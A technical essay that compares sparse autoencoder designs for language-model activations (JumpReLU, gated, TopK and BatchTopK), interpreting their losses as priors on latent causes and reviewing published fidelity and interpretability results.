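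Barbault, Kowalski and Soussen (2022), in *Parameter Estimation in Sparse Inverse Problems Using Bernoulli-Gaussian Prior*, give an iterative algorithm that estimates all of the Bernoulli-Gaussian model's parameters from the data. The weight of the L0 penalty then follows from the estimated rate and slab. In sparse autoencoders, researchers normally choose this weight to get the sparsity they want.

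### Training with an L0 penalty

The obstacle to using L0 in an autoencoder was its gradient. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, found a way round it. Let $u_i$ be the encoder's output for latent $i$ before the activation function, and $\theta_i$ that latent's own learned threshold. The loss is

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{L0},$$

with no L1 term and no auxiliary terms.

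On any one input, a tiny change in $\theta_i$ almost never changes which latents are active. The loss is flat in $\theta_i$ nearly everywhere, so its derivative is zero and gradient descent has nothing to follow. The average loss over many inputs is different, because for some of them $u_i$ lies just above the threshold, and a small increase switches the latent off. The derivative of the average is

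$$\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, d_i\cdot(x-\hat x)\;\big|\;u_i=\theta_i\,\big]-\lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i),$$

where $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the probability density of $u_i$ at the threshold, and $\hat x$ includes half of latent $i$'s contribution when $u_i$ is exactly at the threshold. The expectation is the average squared error that the latent saves on these borderline inputs. If it saves less than $\lambda$, training raises the threshold.

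Inputs exactly on the border don't occur in a finite batch. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use a straight-through estimator, which keeps the jump when computing the output but uses a substitute for its derivative when computing gradients. The substitute is non-zero only if $u_i$ falls in a narrow window around $\theta_i$. They prove that averaging it over a batch estimates the formula above by kernel density estimation, a standard way to estimate a density from nearby samples. The window has to be wide enough to catch some inputs, or the estimate will be noisy, but widening it adds bias. They used a width of 0.001, with activations scaled to a mean squared length of one, and found that the shape of the window made little difference.

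Only the thresholds receive this signal. The L0 term adds nothing to the gradients of the encoder's weights or the dictionary, which are trained only to reconstruct. But the average number of active latents depends on the encoder's weights for the same reason it depends on the thresholds. Training leaves out this dependence, so it doesn't quite minimise the loss that is interpreted as containing a prior. Rajamanoharan and colleagues don't think the missing gradient is necessarily a problem, and compare it to TopK, where the weights are also trained only to reconstruct.

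### What a separate threshold says about a latent

Under the hard-thresholding rule, a threshold of $\theta_i$ corresponds to an inclusion penalty of $\theta_i^2/2\sigma^2$. With noise of standard deviation 1, thresholds of 3 and 4 would mean penalties of 4.5 and 8. If the slabs were equal, the first latent's cause would have to be about 33 times as common as the second's. But the loss applies the same $\lambda$ to both latents, so the different thresholds don't show that training learned this difference in rates.

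In the derivative above, switching on a latent at the border removes an error of $\theta_i^2$ if the latent doesn't interfere with any other, so training settles at $\theta_i = \sqrt\lambda$, which is the hard threshold $\sigma\sqrt{2\eta}$. The density $p_i(\theta_i)$ multiplies the whole expression, so it changes how fast the threshold moves but not where it stops. The cause's rate enters only through this density. A borderline projection produced by noise reduces the squared error exactly as much as one produced by the cause, and the loss doesn't depend on how often each occurs.

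Thresholds can still differ because latents' directions overlap. Suppose that on a fifth of a latent's borderline inputs, its projection comes entirely from an active neighbour that already accounts for it. Switching the latent on adds $\theta_i^2$ to the squared error on those inputs and removes $\theta_i^2$ on the rest. The average saving is $0.8\,\theta_i^2 - 0.2\,\theta_i^2 = 0.6\,\theta_i^2$, so the threshold settles at $\sqrt{\lambda/0.6}$. With $\lambda = 9$, that is 3.87, compared with 3 without overlap. If the neighbour accounts for the projection on half or more of the borderline inputs, there is no saving, and the threshold keeps rising until that proportion falls. A high threshold is therefore better evidence of overlapping directions than of a rare cause. A learned threshold partly makes up for the encoder's inability to explain away, but it also makes the latent miss its cause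 when the cause is weak and no neighbour is active.

All latents share the same penalty, so their priors must have the same ratio of spike to slab. Latents can have different rates only if their slabs differ to compensate. At $\eta = 7.59$, a rate of 1% requires a uniform slab of width 20, and a rate of 10% requires a width of 220. A rate of 0.1% would require a width of about 2. That is narrower than the threshold of 3.90, so under its own prior such a cause could reach the threshold only if noise raised its value.

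Rates as low as this are common in large autoencoders. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained some with about 131,000 latents, of which roughly 70 were active on an average token, a mean firing rate of 0.05%. If the causes were active at the same rate, a uniform slab 20 noise standard deviations wide would imply a threshold of 4.6 noise standard deviations. Whether real thresholds are close to this depends on the noise variance, which the loss does not determine.

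JumpReLU doesn't commit a researcher to the independent spike-and-slab prior. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also trained autoencoders with the penalty

$$\lambda\left(\frac{\mathrm{L0}}{L_{\text{target}}}-1\right)^2,$$

which reached the intended L0 at a similar reconstruction quality. Here the cost of one more latent depends on how many are active already, and below the target it is negative. Read as a prior, this ties the latents together through their number, although the activation function is the same as before.

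### Comparisons with gated and TopK autoencoders

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, gated and TopK autoencoders in 2024 on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google. They trained autoencoders with 131,000 latents on 8 billion tokens, at three layers and three places within each layer. To test fidelity, they replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions and measured how much worse it predicted text. At equal L0, JumpReLU was consistently more faithful than the gated autoencoders and as good as TopK or slightly better.

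The comparison with gated autoencoders is the most informative about the penalty. A gated autoencoder whose two encoder paths share their weights computes the same function as a JumpReLU autoencoder, so the difference in fidelity has to come from training. Both gated variants, which performed about equally well, used an L1 penalty on the path that determines which latents are active, while JumpReLU used an L0 penalty. The gain in fidelity doesn't show which prior is closer to the truth, because the losses also differ in their auxiliary terms and in how their gradients reach the encoder.

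JumpReLU, gated and TopK latents were about equally interpretable. Five people rated 405 latents from 81 autoencoders and found no clear difference between the types. When a language model wrote explanations and used them to predict activations, the average correlation with the actual activations was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for gated autoencoders, but this gap was much smaller than the variation among latents of one type. JumpReLU and TopK had more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than gated autoencoders did, though these were fewer than 0.06% of the total. Rajamanoharan and colleagues called JumpReLU a "mild improvement".

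JumpReLU and TopK also scored similarly in the steering tests that Zhu and colleagues ran in 2025, never more than 1.5 points apart. Their priors make different assumptions about the number of active causes, but neither penalizes magnitude. The similar scores suggest that the lack of a magnitude penalty accounts for much of their advantage over L1, and that neither fidelity nor steering tests can distinguish the two assumptions about the number of causes.

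### What a flat slab expects of weak causes

A uniform slab builds in the assumption that causes are usually strong. With a width of 20, it puts only about a fifth of its probability below the threshold of 3.90, while the cause in the running example has 54% of its magnitudes there. Widening the slab to 200 would strengthen this assumption, leaving 2% of the probability below 3.90 and raising the threshold to 4.45.

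The same framework works with other slabs, and the table gives the joint MAP estimate for each at a rate of 1% and a noise standard deviation of 1.

| Slab | Threshold | Estimate at $s=5$ | Estimate at $s=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 20 | 3.90 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| Exponential, mean 5 | 3.72 | 4.80 | 9.80 |
| Positive half of a Gaussian, standard deviation 5 | 3.66 | 4.81 | 9.62 |

The exponential slab amounts to an L0 penalty plus a weak L1 penalty with $\beta = 0.2$, which subtracts 0.2 from active latents. The Gaussian slab scales them down by 4%. Polson and Sun report a similar pattern for posterior means, where a narrow Gaussian slab shrinks strong values heavily, a narrow Laplace slab behaves more like soft thresholding, and both approach hard thresholding as the slab widens.

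The latent misses this cause mostly because the cause is rare and its weak appearances look like noise, rather than because the slab is flat. If we knew the true prior and switched the latent on whenever the cause was more likely present than absent, the threshold would be 3.45 and the latent would still catch only 51% of the appearances, compared with 47% for the uniform slab.

A flat slab does more harm when a cause has a characteristic strength. Suppose a cause is present on 1% of inputs, always with a magnitude of 3. With a prior that included this fact, the latent would switch on at 3.03 and detect about half of the appearances. With the flat slab, the threshold would be 3.90 and the latent would detect fewer than a fifth. The detected values would average 4.4, because a magnitude of 3 crosses that threshold only when noise pushes it up. Hard thresholding avoids the shrinkage of L1,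 but it overestimates weak causes when it detects them.

These losses barely affect fidelity measures. In the running example, magnitudes below 3.90 make up more than half of the cause's appearances but less than 5% of its total squared magnitude, so an autoencoder could miss them all and still reconstruct the cause's contribution almost perfectly by that measure. Someone who needs the faint appearances, for example to find every input on which a language model represents some concept, would do better to look at $u_i$ before thresholding. In the running example, a projection of 3 gives a code of zero at all three thresholds, although the cause is present on about one in five such inputs.

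## Gated autoencoders: separate rules for presence and strength

A few months before the JumpReLU paper, much the same team at Google DeepMind tried to remove shrinkage while keeping the L1 penalty. An encoder's output determines both whether a latent is active and how large its activation is. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues argue in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that the L1 penalty is needed to determine which latents are active, but only causes bias when applied to their magnitudes. Their gated autoencoder therefore uses a separate path for each.

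### Two paths through one encoder

The gate path computes a score for every latent,

$$\pi = W_{\text{gate}}(x-b) + b_{\text{gate}},$$

and latent $i$ is on if $\pi_i > 0$. The magnitude path has its own weights and offset, and its output counts only where the gate is on:

$$z_i = \begin{cases}\mathrm{ReLU}(u_i) & \text{if } \pi_i > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\text{with}\qquad u = W_{\text{mag}}(x-b) + b_{\text{mag}}.$$

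A second full matrix would make the autoencoder half as large again. To avoid this, the team made each row of $W_{\text{mag}}$ a positive multiple $\rho_i$ of the same row of $W_{\text{gate}}$. Both paths then measure $x$ along the same direction and differ only in scale and offset, so that

$$u_i = \rho_i\pi_i + \theta_i, \qquad \theta_i = b_{\text{mag},i} - \rho_i b_{\text{gate},i}.$$

The score $\pi_i$ is positive exactly when $u_i$ exceeds $\theta_i$. If $\theta_i$ is positive, this is the JumpReLU rule with threshold $\theta_i$.

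In the preprint of the same work, Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a toy example to show what this adds to a ReLU. A cause is present half the time. Its projection is centred on 0 with standard deviation 1 when it is absent, and on 2 with standard deviation 0.5 when it is present. A ReLU uses one number as both the firing threshold and the origin, which is subtracted from the projection. Setting it to 0 gives correct values, but the latent fires on half of the inputs without the cause. Setting it to 1 cuts false firings to 16% of those inputs, but a projection of 2 comes out as 1. Doubling the output corrects that value but turns 1.5 into 1 and 2.5 into 3. Separating the two allows a threshold of 1 and an origin of 0, so every projection above 1 keeps its value.

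The team had not tested this model and warned that it could be "totally off". They also suspected that most features are essentially yes-or-no, and that the coefficient represents the language model's confidence. If so, the slab of a spike-and-slab prior would describe degrees of confidence rather than amounts of something.

### The loss

The natural loss would add $\lambda$ times the L1 norm of the gate's on-off values to the squared error. The L1 norm of a list of zeros and ones is the number of ones, so this would have been an L0 penalty. The team rejected it because the step from off to on has no usable gradient, the problem that they later solved for JumpReLU. They penalised the positive part of the score instead and added a third term:

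$$\|x-\hat x\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_i) \;+\; \|x - b' - D'\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi)\|^2.$$

Here $D'$ and $b'$ are copies of the dictionary and the offset that this term cannot change. Without the third term, only the L1 penalty would act on the gate's offset, and training would keep lowering it until the gates closed. The third term rewards scores that reconstruct $x$ by themselves, so a useful latent keeps a positive score. It also requires a second pass through the decoder, so each training step takes 50% more compute.

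The second and third terms together are the ordinary L1 loss for a ReLU autoencoder with the gate's weights and a fixed dictionary. A gated autoencoder thus contains an L1 autoencoder, which it uses to determine which latents are active, discarding their magnitudes.

Only the first term trains the dictionary, the multiples $\rho_i$ and the magnitude offsets, and only the other two train the gate offsets. All three train the shared rows. Wieciech and colleagues describe the magnitude path as exempt from the L1 penalty. This is true of its outputs, but because the weights are shared, the penalty still influences the directions along which the path measures $x$.

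### Which prior this could be

A gated latent has the form of the Bernoulli-Gaussian model, a switch multiplied by a strength. No term penalises the strength, which corresponds to a flat slab. The spike-and-slab reading holds fully if the dictionary directions are perpendicular and of length 1. In that case, a gate with threshold $\sigma^2\beta$ and a magnitude path without shrinkage give the same codes as an L0 penalty with $\eta = \sigma^2\beta^2/2$. For example, if the noise has standard deviation $\sigma = 1$, $\beta = 3$ matches $\eta = 4.5$.

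The thresholds no longer match when directions overlap. Suppose that the input has no noise, the gate finds the exact L1 solution, and one latent is strongly active while a second has a direction with cosine $\rho$ to the first. The second latent is then on if its true value exceeds $\beta/(1+\rho)$, whereas the best L0 code includes it only if that value exceeds $\sqrt{2\eta/(1-\rho^2)}$.

| Cosine | Value needed with an L1 gate ($\beta = 3$) | Value needed with an L0 penalty ($\eta = 4.5$) | $\eta$ that would match the gate |
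|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.9 | 3.75 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| −0.6 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 18 |

The L1 gate includes latents that point in similar directions more readily than L0 does, and includes latents that partly cancel each other much less readily. No single inclusion penalty reproduces this pattern, so the gate doesn't select the support that an independent spike-and-slab prior would. A trained gate runs in one pass and only approximates either rule.

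The two paths also imply incompatible priors on a cause's strength. With $\beta = 3$, the gate's prior is exponential with a mean of 0.33, while the magnitude path's prior makes a value of 10 as plausible as 0.33. The loss also includes two squared errors for the same activation vector, so reading them as a likelihood would count a single observation twice.

The frozen copy $D'$ raises a more basic difficulty. Changing the dictionary changes the third term, but the dictionary's update ignores this effect. The combined updates therefore aren't the gradient of any one function, so no single prior can yield the whole loss as a negative log posterior.

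The gated autoencoder's loss can still be read partly as a prior, although it doesn't determine the probability that a latent is present. With the dictionary fixed, the two loss terms that train the gate define a MAP problem with an exponential prior. For a given support, the magnitudes match those under a flat slab as closely as a single-pass encoder allows. The penalty also applies to each latent separately and at the same rate, as it would under a product of identical priors.

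### Selecting with L1, refitting without it

Meinshausen's relaxed lasso (2007) may be a better comparison for gated autoencoders than any prior. It first runs the lasso to select variables, then estimates their coefficients with a weaker penalty. According to *Least angle and $\ell_1$ penalized regression* (2008), selection and shrinkage then depend on different parameters. The second parameter, $\phi$, is the fraction of the penalty that remains. With a penalty of 3 and a single projection of 5, the estimate is 2 for the ordinary lasso ($\phi = 1$), 3.5 for $\phi = 0.5$, and 5 for a plain least-squares refit ($\phi = 0$). The selection threshold is 3 in all three cases.

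A gated autoencoder resembles the relaxed lasso with $\phi = 0$. This is an interpretation, since Rajamanoharan and colleagues don't mention the relaxed lasso. They compare their two stages to k-SVD, an older algorithm for learning dictionaries.

*Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022) gives two aims for the relaxed lasso, less bias in the coefficients and fewer noise variables. The second aim matters because, with a single parameter, a threshold high enough to keep noise out also shrinks everything else, so the threshold that predicts best tends to be too low to exclude the noise. The table shows how large this effect can be in the running example, using for each rule the threshold that minimizes the expected squared error between the latent's value and the cause's true value.

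| Rule | Best threshold | Expected squared error | Appearances of the cause that switch the latent on | Inputs on which the latent fires | Share of firings that are only noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, threshold and shrinkage equal | 1.9 | 0.040 | 70% | 3.5% | 80% |
| Threshold with no shrinkage | 3.5 | 0.028 | 51% | 0.5% | 4% |

Removing the shrinkage lowers the error by about 30% and makes the latent fire nearly seven times less often, because a strict threshold no longer reduces accuracy on strong values. But the latent also misses more weak appearances.

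The relaxed lasso's limits probably carry over too. *Some sharp performance bounds for least squares regression with $L_1$ regularization* (2009) reports that, given enough data, the refit can remove the bias if the first stage finds exactly the right variables. If the first stage misses relevant variables, it is hard to guarantee that refitting does no harm. The refit also differs from L0. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (2017) finds that even with no remaining penalty, the relaxed lasso typically has fewer degrees of freedom than best subset selection, the regression counterpart of L0. This means the relaxed lasso's fit usually adapts less to the particular data.

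A gated autoencoder applies one learned rule to all inputs, whereas the relaxed lasso refits the selected variables jointly. Unlike the relaxed lasso, it also learns the dictionary while it selects and refits, so removing the bias can change which directions it finds.

### Shrinkage and reconstruction

To measure shrinkage, Rajamanoharan and colleagues ask by what factor $1/\gamma$ one should multiply all reconstructions to minimise the squared error. The answer is

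$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat x\|^2}{\mathbb{E}[\hat x\cdot x]}.$$

A value of $\gamma$ below 1 indicates shrinkage. Unlike the ratio of lengths that Wright and Sharkey used, $\gamma$ doesn't treat a missing cause as shrinkage. If $x$ contains two perpendicular causes of strength 5 and the reconstruction contains only one of them, at full strength, the ratio of lengths is 0.71 but $\gamma$ is 1.

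The team trained ordinary L1 and gated autoencoders on a one-layer model (GELU-1L), Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. The ordinary ones had 50% more latents, to equalise training compute. The fidelity measure, loss recovered, is 100% if the language model predicts text as well with the reconstructions as with its own activations, and 0% if it does no better than with activations set to zero. The table pairs autoencoders from layer 20 of Gemma-7B that have nearly the same L0.

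| Activations | Type | L0 | Loss recovered | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | L1 | 27.8 | 97.2% | 0.88 |
| | Gated | 28.0 | 98.5% | 1.00 |
| MLP output | L1 | 24.5 | 82.7% | 0.87 |
| | Gated | 24.4 | 87.8% | 1.00 |
| Attention output | L1 | 18.7 | 78.4% | 0.76 |
| | Gated | 18.7 | 86.6% | 1.02 |

The gap in the first pair looks small because zeroing the residual stream (the running sum that each layer adds to) is so destructive. The language model's prediction loss rises from 2.54 to 3.03 with the L1 reconstructions and to 2.79 with the gated ones, about half the increase. A gated autoencoder with 12.3 active latents recovered as much as the L1 autoencoder did with 27.8.

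A $\gamma$ near 1 is good evidence that training worked, but little evidence about the latent causes. The magnitude path can scale all its outputs up or down without penalty, so a converged gated autoencoder should have a $\gamma$ close to 1 even if it activates the wrong latents. Some runs did not converge well, and one gated autoencoder had a $\gamma$ of 2.56.

The paper's main text reports better fidelity than L1 at every site, but an appendix mentions one exception in Gemma-7B. The team also acknowledges that pruning weakly active latents from the L1 autoencoders might easily close part of the gap, because such latents raise L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction.

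### Where the gain comes from

To isolate the effect of correct magnitudes, the team froze trained L1 autoencoders on GELU-1L and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent's magnitude. This adjustment, which is close to a relaxed lasso with a fixed dictionary, removed the shrinkage but produced only a small part of the gated autoencoder's gain in fidelity. The rest must come from better encoder or dictionary directions.

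Three further variants, also on GELU-1L, changed the gated training itself:

- Letting the third loss term update the dictionary reduced fidelity. This supports the idea that the L1 path should not shape the dictionary.
- Removing the multiples $\rho_i$, so that the paths differed only in their offsets, reduced it slightly.
- Giving the two paths entirely separate weights brought no improvement and made fidelity slightly worse.

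The team also replaced the encoders with gradient pursuit, a greedy solver that selects latents one at a time. With this solver, gated dictionaries had a small advantage at most levels of sparsity, but the best L1 dictionary was comparable to the best gated one. The solver improved much less on the gated encoder than on the L1 encoder. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from the encoder, although a greedy solver gives only a rough upper limit on what an encoder could achieve.

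The L1 dictionaries that did best with the solver came from autoencoders trained with about 100 active latents, even when the solver could use only 10 or 30. So a strong L1 penalty appears to damage the directions as well as the magnitudes, and a refit that keeps the directions fixed can't repair them.

Keeping L1 in the gate may still help, because L1 penalises frequent, strong latents more than L0 does. This could explain why gated autoencoders had fewer very frequent latents than JumpReLU ones in the later comparison on Gemma 2 9B. But Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that both types had similar numbers of latents firing on more than 1% of tokens, except at high L0, where gated autoencoders had considerably more. They suggest gated autoencoders may already be close to the best fidelity possible without very frequent latents.

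### The human ratings

Rajamanoharan and colleagues also ran a blinded comparison of how easy the latents are to understand, which fidelity doesn't measure. Five people rated 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and seven rated 192 from Gemma-7B, half from each type of autoencoder. All the raters were authors or colleagues with experience of the task. They scored each latent 0 for uninterpretable, 1 for maybe or 2 for interpretable.

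Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, though a figure caption labels the same interval as 95%. A one-sided test gave $p = 0.06$, and the interval for each language model alone included zero. The advantage came mainly from MLP outputs, where it was 0.40 (interval 0.18 to 0.63), compared with 0.05 for attention outputs and −0.07 for the residual stream. The MLP result needs replication because it comes from one of three sites, and there was no prior reason to expect a difference there.

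The raters looked mostly at the inputs that activated a latent most strongly. The team had hoped that separating the threshold from the origin would mainly clean up the weak activations, which are often noisy in L1 autoencoders. A study focused on the strongest activations could easily miss that improvement.

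## TopK and BatchTopK: a prior on the number of causes

TopK lets a researcher choose how many latents are active. With an L1 or L0 penalty, she chooses a coefficient instead and learns the number only after training. The TopK encoder keeps only the $K$ largest values, and the loss has no sparsity penalty to shrink them. Makhzani and Frey proposed this rule in 2013, and Gao and colleagues applied it to large language models.

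Gao and colleagues also found TopK latents easier to describe than ReLU latents. They used an automatic method that needs little compute and summarises a latent's activations as a set of short token patterns. At a similar L0, the summaries of TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall of those of ReLU latents, with slightly lower precision. This suggests that TopK latents have fewer stray activations.

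### Conditioning on the count

As a density, TopK's prior over codes with exactly $K$ active latents, each at most $\kappa$, is

$$p(z) = \binom{M}{K}^{-1}\kappa^{-K}.$$

Here $\binom{M}{K}$ is the number of ways to choose $K$ latents out of $M$. The negative log of this density is the same for all permitted codes, so the MAP code is whichever of them has the smallest squared error. The bound $\kappa$ doesn't affect the MAP code, provided it is large enough. Unlike with an L0 penalty, $\kappa$ also has no effect on the implied average firing rate, which is $K/M$.

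The same prior follows from a spike-and-slab prior in which every cause has the same rate $\pi$ and a flat slab. Before conditioning, the probability that a particular set $S$ of causes is present is

$$\pi^{|S|}(1-\pi)^{M-|S|}.$$

Under the equal-rate spike-and-slab prior, the probability of a set of active causes depends only on the size of the set. Once we condition on the size being $K$, $\pi$ cancels and all sets of that size are equally probable. TopK therefore assumes what that prior assumes, and also that the number of causes is known in advance and is the same for every input.

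Conditioning on the number of causes makes them slightly dependent. With 16,384 latents and $K = 32$, learning that one cause is present lowers the probability of any other from 32 in 16,384 to 31 in 16,383, a relative drop of about 3%. But once 32 causes are known to be present, the probability of a thirty-third is zero, however strong the evidence for it.

TopK can leave fewer than $K$ latents active, because it also removes negative values. But Gao and colleagues found that the $K$ largest values are almost always positive for reasonable choices of $K$, so "exactly $K$" is a fair description.

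### When the count varies

If 16,384 causes fire independently at equal rates, with 32 present on average, the number present has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{32\left(1-\tfrac{32}{16{,}384}\right)} \approx 5.7.$$

TopK with k = 32 allows no variation in the number of causes. Under the independent prior, only about 7% of inputs would have exactly 32 causes. The typical input would differ from 32 by four or five, and about 6% would differ by 11 or more. Even if the encoder ranks the causes perfectly, TopK drops 11 causes from an input with 43 and adds 11 false ones to an input with 21.

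Noise makes the ranking worse. The next table shows averages for $K = 32$, with magnitudes drawn as in the running example (exponential with mean 5) and noise of standard deviation 1. It assumes the dictionary directions are perpendicular, which makes the encoder's task easier.

| Causes present | Projection needed to enter the top 32 | Causes found | Latents active because of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
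| 21 | 3.03 | 12 | 20 |
| 32 | 3.13 | 17 | 15 |
| 43 | 3.26 | 23 | 9 |

In the second row, nearly half of TopK's active latents are wrong even though it has the right count, because more than 16,000 absent causes can each produce a large projection. An L0 penalty matched to the same rate, with a slab of width 20, would have a threshold of 4.3 for every input. It would find about 9, 14 and 19 causes in the three cases, with almost no false ones. TopK finds more causes, but it must always activate k latents, and its threshold rises when more causes are present.

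Real activations may vary more than this. For example, Lubana and colleagues found that the dimensionality of a language model's activations grows as a text goes on.

### BatchTopK

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed the constraint. For a batch of $n$ inputs, their activation function keeps the $nK$ largest values in the whole batch, so only the average count is fixed. (Other allocation rules fix how often each latent fires across the batch.)

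The matching prior is again an equal-rate spike-and-slab prior, now conditioned on the total for the batch. All ways of placing $nK$ active entries in the batch are equally probable, and the count for one input has a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{K\left(1-\tfrac{K}{M}\right)\left(1-\tfrac1n\right)}.$$

With a batch of one input, BatchTopK is the same as TopK, and the number of active latents per input has a standard deviation of zero. With 16,384 latents and $K=32$, the standard deviation is 4.0 for a batch of two and 5.7 for the batches of 4,096 that Bussmann and colleagues used, about the same as with no constraint on the batch total.

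Inputs in a batch share a fixed total of active latents, so if one input uses 20 more, the others together must use 20 fewer. In a batch of 4,096, that is about 0.005 fewer for each of the others. The prior that Lubana and colleagues published omits this constraint. It is a product over inputs and draws each count separately with mean $K$, so the batch total can vary. For independent causes, the total's standard deviation would be about 360 out of 131,072, or 0.3%, so the product form is a good approximation for large batches. (The absolute difference in their formula is a separate problem.) In the large-batch limit, BatchTopK and an L0 penalty imply the same kind of prior, and differ in whether the researcher sets the average count or the penalty per active latent.

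After training, an input's code shouldn't depend on the other inputs in its batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore take the smallest positive activation kept in each of several batches and use the average as a fixed threshold $\theta$. The autoencoder is then a JumpReLU autoencoder with one threshold for all latents. The average number of active latents per input is no longer fixed either, so it can rise or fall with the number of causes in the text.

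The counts varied widely, with one BatchTopK autoencoder activating a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. The inputs with the fewest active latents were mostly the marker that opens a text, which carries little information. Bussmann and colleagues trained with $K$ at 16, 32 or 64, and for each value, at least one of the counts 1 and 80 is roughly eight or more standard deviations from the prior's mean. Independent causes with equal rates could hardly produce such a spread. But the spread isn't clean evidence about the number of causes, because BatchTopK compares raw values across inputs, so an input whose projections are all large gets more latents even if it has no more causes.

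BatchTopK and TopK have the same loss and the same average L0, so comparing them is a fairly direct test of the fixed count. With 32 active latents on average, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and its reconstructions damaged the language models' predictions less. BatchTopK also did better than JumpReLU on both measures on GPT-2 Small, but on Gemma it preserved predictions better only at $K=16$. The experiments did not test whether the latents were interpretable.

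### Concepts of different dimension

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tested the fixed count on data with a known structure. They generated five clusters of points in a 128-dimensional space, with each cluster standing for one concept. The clusters had similar total variance but filled subspaces of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. In latent-cause terms, the concepts need different numbers of causes.

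The team trained ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders, along with their own design, SpaDE, at a range of sparsity levels. SpaDE activates latents according to the distance between the input and learned prototypes. TopK must use the same number of latents for every cluster, and its error grew with the cluster's dimension. It explained 80% of a cluster's variance only once $K$ exceeded the dimension, and the six-dimensional cluster needed a $K$ of about 8. The other autoencoders used more latents on the larger clusters and explained 80% of the variance of nearly all of them at most settings.

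The fixed count can't be the whole explanation. A dictionary could have one latent for each end of every axis of a cluster. The variance is equal along all axes, but on any one input the largest 32% of coordinates carry about 80% of the squared magnitude. A TopK autoencoder with this dictionary would therefore need only about 20 active latents for the 62-dimensional cluster, plus perhaps one for the cluster's centre. The trained autoencoders needed more than 62, so they must also have learned poor directions or encoded the inputs badly.

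Hindupur and colleagues also tested clusters placed in a plane at different distances from the origin, so that no straight line could separate the inner ones from the rest. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary. A TopK latent fires only if its pre-activation is among the k largest, so the region where it fires is closer to a wedge. They scored latents by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when a latent fires on exactly the concept's inputs. ReLU and JumpReLU reached 1 on a separable outer cluster but no more than about 0.5 on an inner one. TopK scored similarly and fairly low on both, although its best latent captured the outer cluster quite well. SpaDE reached 1 on both.

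This second test provides little evidence about priors on the count. In the model $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, two clusters at different distances along one direction are the same cause at two strengths, and a single latent should respond to both. An autoencoder that doesn't separate them is therefore consistent with the linear model. If the clusters are different concepts, the linear model is wrong, and changing the prior on $z$ won't fix it.

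The first result also appeared in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar. The activations for different parts of speech had different effective dimensions, and TopK needed a different $K$ for each to bring its error below 5%. All of these experiments used mutually exclusive concepts. When concepts overlap, the required $K$ also depends on how many are present at once.

### A count that is too low

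In *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), a summary of their work, Hindupur and colleagues argue that plots of reconstruction error against L0 can't show how well an autoencoder extracts concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show in *Sparse but Wrong* (2026) that the wrong dictionary can even look better on such plots than the correct one.

For example, suppose two causes with perpendicular directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ are each present on 40% of inputs, independently and always with magnitude 1. There is no noise, and a TopK autoencoder can activate only one latent per input. If both causes are present, it activates one of the two latents at random.

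- With the true directions, the autoencoder misses one cause whenever both are present. This happens on 16% of inputs, so the average squared error is 0.16.
- The best direction for a latent is the average activation vector over the inputs on which it is active. When the first latent is active, the second cause is also present a quarter of the time, so the best direction is $d_1 + 0.25\,d_2$. With both directions adjusted in this way, the error is 0.12.

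The wrong dictionary does 25% better than the correct one. Each of its latents includes a little of the other cause, which makes up for the autoencoder's missing slot. TopK's prior gives both explanations the same density, so it doesn't favor the correct one.

Unlike TopK, BatchTopK has one cut-off for the whole batch, so when causes are independent, whether one falls below the cut-off does not depend on which others are present. The offset $b$ can then absorb the average of what is left out, and the directions can stay correct. But if the first cause tends to occur with the second, an active first latent predicts some left-out amount of the second cause, and its direction gains a positive multiple of $d_2$. If the two causes tend not to occur together, it gains a negative multiple.

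Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found this pattern with five causes in 20 dimensions. Each cause was present 40% of the time, so two were present on average, and the first had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an average of 2 active latents learned all five directions. Another, with an average of 1.8, started from the correct dictionary but moved away from it, mixing the first cause into the latents for the other four. The mixed-in part was negative when the correlation was −0.4, and there was no mixing when the causes were uncorrelated.

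Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main theorem fits these results less well than they suggest. They prove that for a TopK autoencoder without offsets, the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error if some inputs have more than $K$ causes. The proof requires only that causes occur together, and it always yields positive mixing. They remark that the sign flips for anti-correlated causes, but the proof doesn't show why it would. The likely explanation is that the trained autoencoders have offsets. They also expect their BatchTopK results to hold for TopK, which they didn't test. TopK may well do worse, since it mixes independent causes in the example above.

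A larger simulation had 50 correlated causes in 100 dimensions, with unequal firing rates and 11 causes present on average.

| Average L0 | What the autoencoder learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixed several causes, and those for frequent causes were worst |
| 11 | All 50 directions |
| 18 | Many correct latents, along with others that mixed causes |

At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, while an autoencoder with the true directions had an error of 4.88. A researcher who chose between them by squared error at equal L0 would therefore reject the one with the true directions.

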